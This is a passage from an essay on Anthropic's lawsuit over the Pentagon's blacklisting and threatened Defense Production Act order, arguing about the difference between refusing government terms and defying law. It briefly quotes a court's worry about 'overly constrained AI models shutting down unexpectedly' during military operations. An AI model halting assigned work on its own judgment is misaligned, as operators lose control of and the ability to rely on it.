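Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case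 was still ongoing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The outcome matters to people who think companies may never defy the law, because their position depends on companies having lawful ways to refuse. Losing a customer is a normal consequence of turning down its terms. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, because it covered business that had nothing to do with the military. If governments could punish refusal that severely, a company with a moral objection would have more reason to agree to the terms and then secretly evade them.

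### If the Pentagon had compelled Anthropic

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. If he had issued a valid order, refusing it would have been defiance. Telling the company to comply or leave would not have helped, because the order would have forbidden it to leave.

The view that value laws are a special case would have given Anthropic little support. Claude would not have had to profess any opinion, so a permission to defy only laws that force opinions would not have applied. One of the company's two objections was also largely technical. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, a claim of the same kind as an engineer's complaint that three days is too short to diagnose an incident. Its objection to domestic surveillance was more clearly about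 values, since the company calls such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Someone who thinks Anthropic could rightly have defied an order about autonomous weapons would therefore do better to argue that companies may defy any law that is bad enough. They would then have to accept that this could include a dangerous safety law. They would also have to weigh the risk that an unreliable weapon could kill civilians against the D.C. Circuit majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

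Hegseth never issued the order, so the dispute did not test any of these arguments. It also cannot show whether a company that defies a value law will go on to defy safety regulation, because Anthropic broke neither kind of law. It is better evidence of how easily people confuse refusing the government's terms with defying the law. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution", although nothing in the Constitution required the company to accept the Pentagon's terms.
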